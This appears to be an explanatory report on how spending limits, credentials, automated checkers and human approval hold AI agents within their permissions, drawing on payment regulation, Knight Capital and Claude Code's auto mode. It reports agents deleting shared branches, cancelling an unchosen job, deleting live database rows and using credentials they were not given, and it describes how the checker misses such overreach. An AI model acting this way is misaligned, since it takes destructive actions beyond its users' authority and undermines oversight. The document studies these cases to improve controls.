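EU payment law has used a cumulative cap since 2019. When customers pay online, their bank must normally confirm who they are through two independent checks, such as a password and a code on their phone. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) lets the bank skip this for a remote payment of up to €30 if it applies one of two limits: earlier payments since the last check must either total no more than €100 or number no more than five. Because only earlier payments count, the payment that takes the total past €100 can still go through. Under that limit, a thief with stolen card details could make four payments of €30, totalling €120, before the bank had to check. The FCA's *Article 16 Low-value transactions*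 (2021) gives the equivalent British limits as £25, £85 and five payments.

These checks confirm who is paying rather than whether the purchase is wise, but the regulators faced the same choice as the shop. They also tied a separate exemption to measured error. A bank or other payment provider may skip the checks on card payments it judges to be low-risk, up to a limit that depends on its fraud rate. The limit is €100 if the rate is no more than 0.13%, €250 if it is no more than 0.06%, and €500 if it is no more than 0.01%. A provider whose rate stays too high for two consecutive quarters loses the exemption for that range of payments until the rate comes back down.

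Under the shop's formula, the threshold multiplied by the error rate would be the same at every step. In the regulation, this product is 13 cents, 15 cents and 5 cents, so the law is about three times as strict for the largest payments. Unlike *Minimal Oversight*, the regulation combines payments that went through the checks with payments that skipped them when it measures the rate. A provider that checks most payments carefully could have a low overall rate even if fraud was common among the unchecked ones. But providers must record fraud under each exemption separately, so a regulator can look for this.

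The limits are still in force but may change. The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) reports that the European Parliament has provisionally scheduled its final vote on a new Payment Services Regulation for 14 December 2026, and most of the new rules would apply from late 2028 or 2029. According to the lawyers Zammit and Savona, the agreed text clarifies the low-value exemption and calls for the European Banking Authority to update the technical standards, which contain the amounts.

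### One fault, many errors

The formula also doesn't account for whether errors are spread out or happen all at once. Suppose the branch pays 1,000 refunds a day, averaging €100. If 2% are wrong every day, it loses about €2,000 a day and can plan for it. If the agent makes no mistakes for 49 days and gets every refund wrong on the fiftieth, the average loss is the same, but the branch loses €100,000 in one day. Few of those refunds would be large enough for anyone to review.

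A limit on the number or value of refunds per hour contains the damage from a fault that makes the agent pay too often, but not from one that sends a normal volume of refunds to the wrong people. To catch the second kind, staff could check ten randomly chosen refunds each morning and pause the agent if two or more are wrong. At the usual 2% error rate, this would cause a false alarm on fewer than one day in fifty, and the checks would cost €40 a day.

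Knight Capital, an American stockbroking firm, lost more than $460 million in 2012 because it had no working limit of this kind. Its customers' orders passed through a router, a program that divided large orders into small ones and sent them to stock exchanges. *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), from the SEC, the US markets regulator, describes what went wrong. In late July, Knight installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. That server still had an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function originally counted completed trades so it could stop once it had filled a customer's order, but a change in 2005 had disconnected the counter. The new code reused the setting that had once switched the old function on.

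When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server received 212 customer orders and kept trading long after it had filled them. In 45 minutes the router made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. The trades averaged about 100 shares, and the eventual loss was roughly $115 per trade. A rule requiring approval for any trade likely to lose more than $250 might have let nearly all of them through.

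Knight had limits, including a cap on the price of individual orders and a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted trades accumulated. But it had not connected the account limit to anything that could stop the router, and the positions grew to about $6.65 billion. If they had grown at an even pace, they would have passed $2 million within the first second, so an automatic stop at that limit could have prevented almost the entire loss.

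Instead, Knight depended on people watching a screen that did not display the limits. Senior staff saw the positions growing but could not quickly tell where they came from. Then the technology team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function on those too. An internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody had acted on them.

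Knight paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) also criticised Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. That control would have shown millions of orders going out for 212 coming in, without anyone having to set a tolerable loss in advance.

Knight's router ran on conventional code. Companies that use AI agents have a further reason to set a limit for the whole organisation because, as the World Economic Forum notes, many of their agents may run on the same model and share its flaws. If one flaw affects twenty agents, each with a daily limit of €5,000, they could lose €100,000 in a day. The organisation-wide limit has to take effect automatically, for example through credentials that stop working once the agents' combined spending reaches it.

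### Harm that money cannot undo

To use the formula, somebody has to estimate how much a mistake would cost. This is easy for a refund, although even a payment can be hard to reverse. Under the agreed text of the EU's new payment rules (Council of the European Union, 2026), customers generally can't revoke a payment order once their bank has received it.

Pricing some harms gives absurd results. Suppose a housing agency values a wrongful eviction at €1 million, and its software wrongly evicts one family in 500,000 cases. A review that catches 80% of errors would cost €4 per case and save an average of €1.60, so under the formula the software could evict people without review. Governments do price small risks of death, for instance when deciding whether a road needs a crash barrier, but those risks are spread across thousands of unknown drivers. A wrongful eviction takes a home from a particular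 family that an official could have spoken to first.

Organisations can deal with this by asking whether an action can be undone before asking how much it is worth. The World Economic Forum recommends stricter limits for irreversible actions. Often an agent can take a reversible step and leave the final one to a person. Armesto and Kolb suggest letting a security agent disconnect a suspicious computer but not delete its data. The refund agent could likewise freeze an account that looks fraudulent, while staff decide whether to close it and erase its history. This works less well when waiting also does permanent harm, as it can in an emergency.

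Users seem to make a similar distinction. Pochampally and An (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 university students complete five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, a general-purpose AI agent. The students gave it wide freedom when it offered advice or the stakes were low, but wanted to confirm actions that were irreversible and visible to other people. When the agent acted without showing them a preview, they regretted delegating the task even if they rated the result a success. The study is small, and students may be more comfortable with AI agents than most people, but it suggests that a threshold based only on money would leave out users' concerns about whether an action can be undone and who will see it.

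### Canada's four impact levels

Canada's federal government builds reversibility into a scoring system for automated decisions. Before a department uses such a system, it must complete the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. The percentage score places the system in one of four levels. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* attaches requirements to each level, and in 2024 the main ones were:

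| Level | Score | Typical effects | Who makes the final decision | Who must approve the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Reversible and brief | Software may | Nobody in particular |
| II | 26–50% | Likely reversible and short-term | Software may | Nobody in particular |
| III | 51–75% | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | A person | The department's deputy head |
| IV | 76–100% | Irreversible and perpetual | A person | The Treasury Board |

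Systems above impact Level I also need outside review, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. The main advantage of impact levels over a monetary threshold is that a department does not have to put a price on a refused visa or a lost disability benefit.

Adding up points has its own problems, though. The questions about impact, which include reversibility, are worth at most 52 points, or about 31% of the total. A system with the worst possible impact score would stay in Level II unless it scored at least 35 points elsewhere, for example for using sensitive data. The tool also deducts 15% from a system's risk score if the department earns at least 80% of the points available for safeguards such as consultation and audit trails. A system with 90 points would then fall from 53% to about 45%, below the level at which a person must make the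 final decision.

The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring answer when they do not know the right one. An agent following the same principle would pay a refund when it couldn't find the order. A department that knows little about its system should instead have to involve people more, at least until it understands the system better.

### Narrow and preparatory tasks

The EU's AI Act sets a threshold by the kind of task instead of a score. It classes software for certain purposes, such as recruitment and credit scoring, as high-risk, which brings duties that include human oversight. Article 6(3) exempts a system built for one of these purposes if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. To qualify, the system must do one of the following:

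- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed, such as polishing the wording of a letter;
- detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepare for an assessment, for example by translating or indexing the files.

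A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate things such as a person's reliability or performance at work. Software that files job applications by vacancy may therefore qualify, but software that ranks the applicants by likely performance does not. Nor can a company claim the exemption by describing a score like SCHUFA's as mere preparation.

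The company that supplies the system makes the assessment itself and must document it. The assessment is difficult because the system's influence depends on how customers use it. A tool that translates applicants' letters is preparatory if the recruiter can consult the originals. But if the recruiter can't read the original language, and the tool turns "I managed a team" into "I was in a team", the translation may determine who gets an interview.

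## How an AI agent is held within its permissions

A threshold has no effect unless something stops the agent there. Suppose a business owner tells her agent, "Handle my travel to the Milan trade fair," without setting a spending limit or saying whether it may buy a non-refundable ticket. A non-refundable flight costs €180 and a refundable one €260. The agent may have to guess which she wants, and if it wrongly buys the non-refundable ticket, she will find out when she tries to cancel.

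She could add, "Spend no more than €500, and buy only refundable tickets." This is clearer, but it is still only text that the model reads alongside flight listings, hotel pages and earlier messages. The model will usually follow it, but could make a €600 purchase if it adds up the prices wrongly or loses track of the limit during a long task. To prevent that, software outside the model has to control the payment and refuse anything over the limit.

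### From the instruction to the purchase

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys recent research on such controls. The woman's request first has to become a grant of authority that a program can check. Her agent's software might propose a grant, valid until Friday, to book only refundable flights and hotels for the dates of the fair, for no more than €500 in total. She should check the grant before confirming it, because the software will enforce a mistaken limit as strictly as a correct one. Bucci and Lu warn that a credential can record a class of permitted actions without their purpose, so a credential for "travel up to €500" would also cover a weekend in Rome unrelated to the fair.

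The agent then searches for flights, which requires no authority to spend. When it finds a suitable one, it proposes a specific purchase, such as a refundable seat for €260. A separate program compares the proposal with the grant. It checks the dates and the type of ticket, adds the price to the total of earlier purchases, and confirms that the woman has not withdrawn her permission. If the purchase passes, the program pays with card details that the agent never receives. If the purchase falls outside the grant, the program can request her approval. If the program cannot complete the check, perhaps because the record of earlier purchases is unavailable, Bucci and Lu say it should refuse the purchase.

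Bucci and Lu recommend checking the agent's authority when it acts. If the agent logs in at nine o'clock and the woman withdraws its authority at ten, a check made only at login would still let it buy a ticket at five past ten. The fare might also rise between the search and the payment, so the program has to check the price the airline will actually charge.

Sometimes nobody knows whether an action has happened. If the airline's website stops responding after the agent submits the payment, the agent could buy a second ticket by trying again. Zhou and Zhang give uncertain retries like this as one reason checking the initial request is not enough. A cautious program would count the €260 as spent until the airline confirmed that the first purchase had failed.

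A single task may also need several permissions. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user asks an assistant to write a report from approved records and send it to a named person. Permission to read the records does not entitle the assistant to upload them to an outside processing service or share the draft with another agent for review. Similarly, the woman's agent may need her passport number to book the flight, but that is no reason to let it give the number to every hotel it contacts.

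### Least privilege, credentials and budgets

Least privilege is the long-standing security principle that a person or program should have only the permissions needed for the task. It is easier to apply to conventional software, because developers write the steps in advance and can list what each one needs. An agent works out many of its steps as it goes. To find the date of the trade fair, it could search the woman's mailbox or look at the organiser's public website. Either would probably work, but only the mailbox search exposes her private correspondence.

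Zhou and Zhang conclude that the choice of plan determines how much authority an agent needs. They describe a system called MiniScope, which selects permissions to cover a plan the agent has proposed. Those permissions may prove insufficient if the agent discovers halfway through that the organiser's website is out of date. Another system, Progent, checks each use of a tool against a policy and requires approval to expand that policy. The woman's agent could begin with public websites and her calendar, and ask for access to the mailbox only if those failed.

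A scoped credential enforces such a limit. OAuth, a widely used standard, lets a user allow an application to act in their account without sharing the password. The application receives a token, a piece of data that the service recognises, with a stated scope and duration. An agent whose token only allows it to read a calendar until Friday cannot use that token to send email, whatever its instructions.

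An expiry date also limits how long a token works if a user withdraws it or forgets to. Some services check tokens without contacting the system that issued them, so a withdrawn token can keep working until it expires. This could be up to a month for a 30-day token, but only ten minutes for a ten-minute one. Short-lived tokens reduce this risk, but the agent has to renew them more often, and a failed renewal can interrupt its work.

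*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) argues that OAuth suits AI agents badly because a token's contents stay fixed after it is issued. An employee might want an email agent to read a mailbox only while the agent operates inside the company's network. The token can record permission to read the mailbox, but another system has to check the agent's location each time the agent tries to read it.

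Budgets need a running total that covers every purchase. Suppose the woman's agent tries to buy the €260 flight and a €300 hotel stay at the same moment. If the program checks both requests against the full €500 budget before deducting either purchase, it will approve both and she will spend €560. Bounded Agents, another system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, keeps a record of the session and its budget so that it can reject prohibited combinations of actions. Its guarantee assumes that the system decides on one request at a time. The hotel request would then wait until the flight had reduced the budget to €240, and the program would refuse it.

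### When one agent hires another

Attenuation means that each further delegation can narrow the authority it passes on but never widen it. Suppose the woman's agent hires a second agent that specialises in hotels. The chain might look like this:

| Who acts | What they may buy | Spending limit | Until |
|---|---|---|---|
| The woman | Anything her card allows | €5,000 | Her card expires |
| Her agent | Refundable flights and hotels for the fair | €500 | Friday |
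| The hotel agent | Refundable rooms in Milan | €200 | Thursday |

If A₁, A₂ and A₃ are the sets of actions open to the woman, her agent and the hotel agent, attenuation requires A₃ ⊆ A₂ ⊆ A₁, so each agent can take only actions that are also open to whoever delegated to it. If her agent mistakenly told the hotel agent it could spend up to €800, a proper check would still refuse anything above €500, because it would apply every limit in the chain.

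However, narrowing each grant does not control the total. Her agent could hire three hotel agents and let each spend €200, for a total of €600 from a €500 budget. All the agents' spending has to count toward the same running total.

Cryptography can stop an agent from removing a limit. Zhou and Zhang mention a system called CAPMAS that uses tokens called macaroons. A service issues a macaroon with a code calculated from a secret key. To add the restriction "hotels only", software calculates a new code from the old code and those words, then passes on the token with only the new code. The hotel agent that receives it can add further restrictions in the same way, but it cannot work out the old code, which it would need to get the wider permission. The service repeats the calculation with its secret key and rejects any token whose code does not match.

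The woman's agent can still exceed her permissions if the hotel agent relies on what it is told instead of on the token. Suppose she has allowed only refundable bookings, but rooms are selling quickly and her agent tells the hotel agent to book a non-refundable one for €190. The hotel agent receives its task from her agent, so it treats that message as her instruction. If it pays with a token that carries her restrictions, the check will block the booking. But if it uses its operator's own account, which can book any room, the purchase will go through and she will be left with a room she cannot cancel.

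Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a problem with delegation in Claude Code, the company's agent for writing software. When Claude Code gives part of a task to a subagent, the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so the whole task looks authorised. Anthropic therefore runs an automated check at delegation, when it can still compare the task with what the user requested, and blocks the task if necessary. A second check runs when the subagent returns its work, because something the subagent read may have changed its behaviour, but this check can only add a warning to the results.

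Zhou and Zhang's general principle is that information may influence a decision without granting authority. An agent can learn from a hotel's website that the hotel wants payment in advance, but neither the website nor a second agent that repeats the request can give the first agent permission to pay in advance.

Withdrawing authority from a chain is harder when several people use the same agent. If the woman and a colleague have both authorised the hotel agent, her withdrawal should not cancel the colleague's booking. VERA, another system in the survey, represents the delegations as a network and lets a shared agent keep its access as long as one independent line of authorisation remains. The hotel agent could then still act for the colleague, but it would need to keep the two customers' permissions separate.

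### Claude Code's three tiers

Claude Code can read and change files and run commands on a programmer's computer. In manual mode, it asks the user to approve each command or change. Users accept 93% of these requests, which raises the question of how closely they read them. Users can also turn the requests off, but Anthropic considers this unsafe in most situations. Auto mode is a compromise between the two that sorts actions into three tiers.

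The first tier contains actions that Claude Code may always take, such as reading files and searching their text, because these do not change anything. Users can add narrow permissions, such as permission to run a program that formats code. Auto mode suspends permissions broad enough to let the agent run almost any command, because they would bypass the check on the most damaging actions.

The second tier covers edits to files in the project the user is working on. These go ahead without a check because programmers normally keep earlier versions and can review or reverse a change. A programmer might lose an hour to a mistake here, whereas a mistake in a shared database could affect thousands of customers.

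Everything else, including most commands, requests to websites and changes outside the project, goes to an automated check. A separate language model reads the user's messages and Claude Code's proposed action. Anthropic first removes Claude Code's explanations so that a plausible but mistaken justification cannot affect the decision. The model starts with a quick yes-or-no judgement that leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, it reviews the action again with more careful reasoning.

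The checker treats whatever the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, a user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of code kept alongside the main one. The agent found branches on a shared server and tried to delete them. Auto mode would block the deletion because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the running job with the most similar name. The user had authorised cancelling a job but had not chosen that one, and it could have belonged to a colleague.

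When the checker blocks an action, Claude Code receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it has to stop and ask the user. If no user is present, the session ends instead.

Anthropic tested the checker on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary use of Claude Code. The quick judgement alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions, or about 850 if nearly all were harmless. Adding careful reasoning reduced this to 0.4%, or about 40, but also let more harmful actions through. On 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone further than the user wanted, the checker's miss rate rose from 6.6% to 17%, or about nine cases. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

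In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, a user might have asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the checker took this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic concludes that auto mode is much safer than turning approvals off, but may be worse than having a person carefully read every request. These results are for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic has since built better models, so a newer checker may do better.

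The checker is separate from the agent it supervises, but it is also a language model, so it can misread instructions too. An expired token or a missing password sets a firmer limit, because the service will refuse the request whatever the agent says. Anthropic reports that its models have sometimes used credentials they were not given for the task, which is a good reason to keep spare credentials out of an agent's reach even when a checker is running.

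### What is in use and what is proposed

Auto mode works because Anthropic controls both the agent and the checker. When the woman's agent deals with a hotel chain, an airline and a bank, each of them needs some way to confirm what she has allowed. Several proposals address this:

| Approach | How it carries the user's limits | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth and current agent protocols | In tokens with broad, fixed scopes | In use |
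| Authenticated delegation | In credentials that link the user, the agent and its scope | Proposed, using identity systems already in use |
| Relational authorisation for agents | In a network of relationships that software consults before each action | Research design, built on technology already in use |
| Intelligent AI Delegation | In a wider agreement about responsibility, monitoring and trust | Proposed framework |
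| Signed payment mandates | In purchase terms that the user has signed digitally | Published specification |

Protocols in use include the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent, which connects agents to one another. Zhou and Zhang note that these protocols standardise how systems identify themselves but describe permissions only coarsely. Zhu and Cai likewise find that they help systems work together but do not establish that a delegation is trustworthy. A hotel's system could confirm that it was connected to the woman's agent but have no record that she wanted only refundable rooms.

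Tobin South and colleagues proposed authenticated delegation in 2025 to give services this missing information. A service would receive credentials that identify the woman, identify the agent separately and state what she has allowed, instead of letting the agent log in as if it were her. The service could then recognise an automated request and apply her limits to it. The approach extends OAuth and related standards, so companies could reuse much of what they have. It also inherits a weakness that Ibrahim and Li see in OAuth. When one agent delegates a task to another, which delegates to a third, the chain may need several nested tokens.

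Ibrahim and Li, who work at Huawei, propose storing the delegations in a network of relationships. A conventional system might record that the woman owns a document and that owners may edit it. To decide whether she can edit the document, the software looks for a path connecting her to it. Google's Zanzibar and its open-source equivalent, OpenFGA, already work this way. Ibrahim and Li add agents and delegations to the network. An action is allowed only if the existing rules would permit it and the agent also has a valid delegation covering it. In one of their examples, an agent may edit proposals but not budgets. Because the software checks the network before each action, a user can withdraw the agent's authority by removing a single link, without waiting for a token to expire. Ibrahim and Li prove some properties of the design and measure its speed on large artificial datasets, but these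 results do not show how well it would handle a real company's inconsistent records.

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, the Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev and colleagues, covers more than permissions. It treats delegation as a series of decisions about who does a task, who is responsible for it and how closely to monitor it. Tasks whose results are easy to check, such as mathematical proofs, can go to agents that people have little reason to trust. Open-ended research needs a more trusted agent or expensive supervision. The paper also recommends that agents question a request that is ambiguous in context, even if it breaks no rule. In the Milan example, the hotel agent would ask whether the woman knew that the room was non-refundable. This could catch mistakes that no written limit covers, but the practice would be hard to enforce because it depends on the hotel agent noticing the problem.

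A signed payment mandate is narrower and easier to check. The best-known version is Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025. A user can sign the contents and price of a shopping basket, or conditions for purchases the agent will make later. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a private key can produce, and it no longer matches if anyone changes the text. The woman might sign a mandate for one refundable room costing up to €200. If the agent then tries to book a €220 room, the hotel or payment company can see that the price exceeds her limit.

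The signature is good evidence of what she agreed to, which would help in a dispute over the charge, but it does not show that the agent found a sensible room at a fair price. Similarly, Zhu and Cai point out that a published specification is evidence of how systems should communicate, not that companies have implemented it correctly.

### Rules for a model's own conduct

All these systems limit an agent from outside the model. Developers also train models to behave in certain ways, and some publish the intended rules. Microsoft's AI division released a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models in September 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026), models must stay within their authorised scope and respect any attempt to interrupt, correct or shut them down. The code takes precedence over the policies of the company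 operating the model, which take precedence over the user's instructions. Neither the company nor the user can override the requirements on human control.

Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* reports that a model should fail a task if it cannot finish it without breaking the code. This matters because developers often reward models for completing tasks, and a model trained that way may treat a limit as an obstacle. Under Microsoft's rule, an agent that could not find a refundable room within budget should tell the woman instead of booking something she had excluded.

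Microsoft has not yet trained any models on the code, so its effect on model behaviour is unknown. The company consulted the public on the draft for six weeks and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

Even after training, a rule of conduct and an external limit would fail in different ways. The payment program will block any purchase that breaks the woman's €500 limit, however the model behaves, but it will allow a refundable €190 room 40 kilometres from the fair. A well-trained model might realise that she would not want that room, but it might also misunderstand her or give too much weight to finishing the job. Ibrahim and Li argue that instructions to a model are not reliable enough once it has powerful tools, and that fixed rules outside the model should enforce its permissions. Their argument is convincing for spending, deletion and access to private data, where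 software can state the limit exactly, but a vague request such as "somewhere nice near the fair" may not provide an exact limit to enforce.

### Permission from the platform

The woman can authorise her agent to use her account at an online shop, but the shop may not want agents there. Amazon and Perplexity have been in a lawsuit over whether a user's consent is enough. Perplexity is an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for the user.

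Before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon told the company that its AI products could not use the store. Perplexity chose not to send a signal that would have shown Amazon when an agent was active, according to the National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website*. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026 a federal judge ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems. She reasoned that a platform can withdraw a third party's access even if the user still consents to it, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). The appeals court suspended the order while it considered the case.

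On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, overturned the order, relying on how Comet works. The assistant sends screenshots of the browser to Perplexity, whose servers reply with instructions about where to go next. Only the browser on the user's computer communicates with Amazon. The court therefore thought it likely that the user was the one accessing Amazon's computers, with Perplexity's help. It described the assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The court also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal liability.

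This was a narrow victory for users. The court was considering only a temporary order and two computer-access laws, and it left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds. It added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service, so a user who sends an agent to the store may be breaking a contract even if they aren't hacking. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on McCarthy's analysis, thinks people may break rules they have never read if every website can set binding conditions, but he also thinks website owners need some power to keep out visitors who harm their systems.

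On 10 September the appeals court rejected Amazon's request to reconsider, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Later that month Amazon used its terms of service against Muse, Meta's personal agent. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message that an unauthorised agent was violating the conditions they had agreed to. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta had refused a request to remove Amazon from Muse.

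Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. It objects that Meta's agent, Muse, does not identify itself, appears to store customers' login details, and bypasses the personalised parts of Amazon's shopping pages. Meta had already said that Muse cannot see passwords or payment details because it uses them from secure storage. Both companies may be right about the login details, since an agent can use a stored password without being able to read it. It is still unclear whether Amazon has to trust Meta's storage.

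The argument for users is that they already have the right to do these things by hand. If the woman may compare 40 desk lamps on Amazon and order one, it is not obvious why she may not have software do it for her. Platforms also have commercial reasons to object. Perplexity said that agents "don't have eyeballs" for the advertising Amazon shows its customers (quoted in The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*). Its point is fair, but Amazon's security concerns can be valid even if it also wants to protect its advertising. Automated shopping can increase the load on a website and make fraud harder to detect, and some of these problems affect customers who do not use agents.

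*Delegation Rights* proposes a compromise called certified delegation. An agent would qualify by proving that it acts with the user's permission, keeps records, limits how often it contacts the platform, collects no more data than it needs, and stops when the user withdraws consent. A platform could not turn away a certified agent merely because it was automated, but could still exclude any other agent. The paper's economic model suggests that this would work better than giving platforms or users complete control. Developers have less reason to invest in agents if platforms can block them at will, and too little reason to pay for safety measures that mostly protect other people if users can send any agent they like. These results come from illustrative simulations rather than data about Amazon or any other company.

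No such certificate exists yet, and much would depend on who wrote the standard. Amazon could make the requirements so strict that it could again refuse every agent, while Perplexity would have reasons to make them easy to meet. Until the standard is settled, platforms and developers will keep arguing in court. On 1 December, Law360 reported that a judge had dismissed some of Amazon's revised claims but let those about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads continue (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

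A rule that suits shops may not suit messaging services. *Delegation Rights* contrasts the Amazon case with a dispute in China between the messaging app WeChat and Doubao, an AI assistant. The woman's agent mostly handles her own information and public listings when it compares lamps, but when it summarises her messages it also reads what her friends and customers wrote, and they have not agreed to that.

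## Whether human approval catches errors

When an agent reaches the limit of its permissions, it usually asks a person. The answer can supply a preference that nobody has stated, such as whether the traveller to Milan would accept a non-refundable ticket. It can also stop a mistake, but only if the person notices it. Lawmakers and companies often rely on approval to stop mistakes, but people can be surprisingly bad at noticing them. Approvers stopped about one in seven dangerous commands in one experiment published in 2026, and about three in five unrequested actions in another published that year.

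### What the law asks of the approver

The EU's AI Act describes in some detail what an approver must be able to do. Article 14, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page gives with this year's amendments, requires suppliers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the person in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
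- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse it;
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 also requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. These duties will apply to the Act's listed high-risk uses from 2 December 2027, according to the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

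Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, but note that it requires only awareness of the bias. It also places this duty on the supplier, although the bias arises in the customer's offices. A supplier can put a warning on the screen but can't stop the customer from giving each reviewer 300 cases a day.

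Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the duty to be hard to enforce. A regulator would need to know the right decision to prove that a reviewer relied too heavily on the machine, and for many job or loan applications nobody knows what that is. They suggest that the technical standards being prepared for the Act should refer to current research on how people work with AI, and that suppliers and customers should both be accountable for the result.

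### One dangerous command per session

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode, the automated check in Claude Code, the default for most individual and team subscribers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that compared this check with human approval. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if the tester approved it.

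The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's rate stayed the same.

Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which makes it possible to work out what they would have caught together:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
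|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers to auto mode would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, because they caught only 6 of the 116 that the check missed, or about 5%. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a tired person adds little once the check has caught the obvious cases.

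Anthropic sells Claude Code, and fewer interruptions make it more useful, so the company had an interest in this result. The gap is too large to be due to chance, but the setting might explain part of it. The testers were not working on their own projects and would have lost nothing if a database had been deleted. A developer with two years of work on the same computer may read requests more carefully. On the other hand, developers doing their own work aren't being evaluated, and they may see hundreds of harmless requests before a dangerous one.

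The commands were also clearly dangerous, which made them easier for the automated check to catch. Errors are harder to detect when the user may have consented to the action, as in the earlier test on real cases of overreach, where the check missed 17%. The decline in human performance may also partly reflect who reached the later requests, since people who click without reading get to their fiftieth request sooner.

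Data from ordinary use suggest the same conclusion. Users approve 97% of individual permission requests, up from the 93% Anthropic reported earlier. This doesn't prove that they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 97% of requests were harmless. However, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for whole tasks.

Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The agent did serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, another AI model graded the harm, and the sample included only flagged sessions.

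### Why approvers stop reading

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from repeatedly answering the same kind of request. People with it may stop reading the requests or turn them off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) run without a request. In nearly all these cases, the rule was broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all requests turned off.

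*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents and users' files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent had automatic approval, a setting nicknamed "YOLO mode". In 31, the approval request gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains, which the request doesn't show.

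Developers who check an agent's code closely don't necessarily check its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers can inspect the code later, but a command that copies a password to another computer may leave no trace in the code.

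In the survey, developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who knew of none. The survey can't show why, and heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more requests. But the result offers little support for the idea that telling approvers about a risk is enough to make them look for it.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had better results with people. In Yan's experiment, 113 participants without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested. One group decided whether to approve each action, a second relied on an automated reviewer, and a third set rules in advance.

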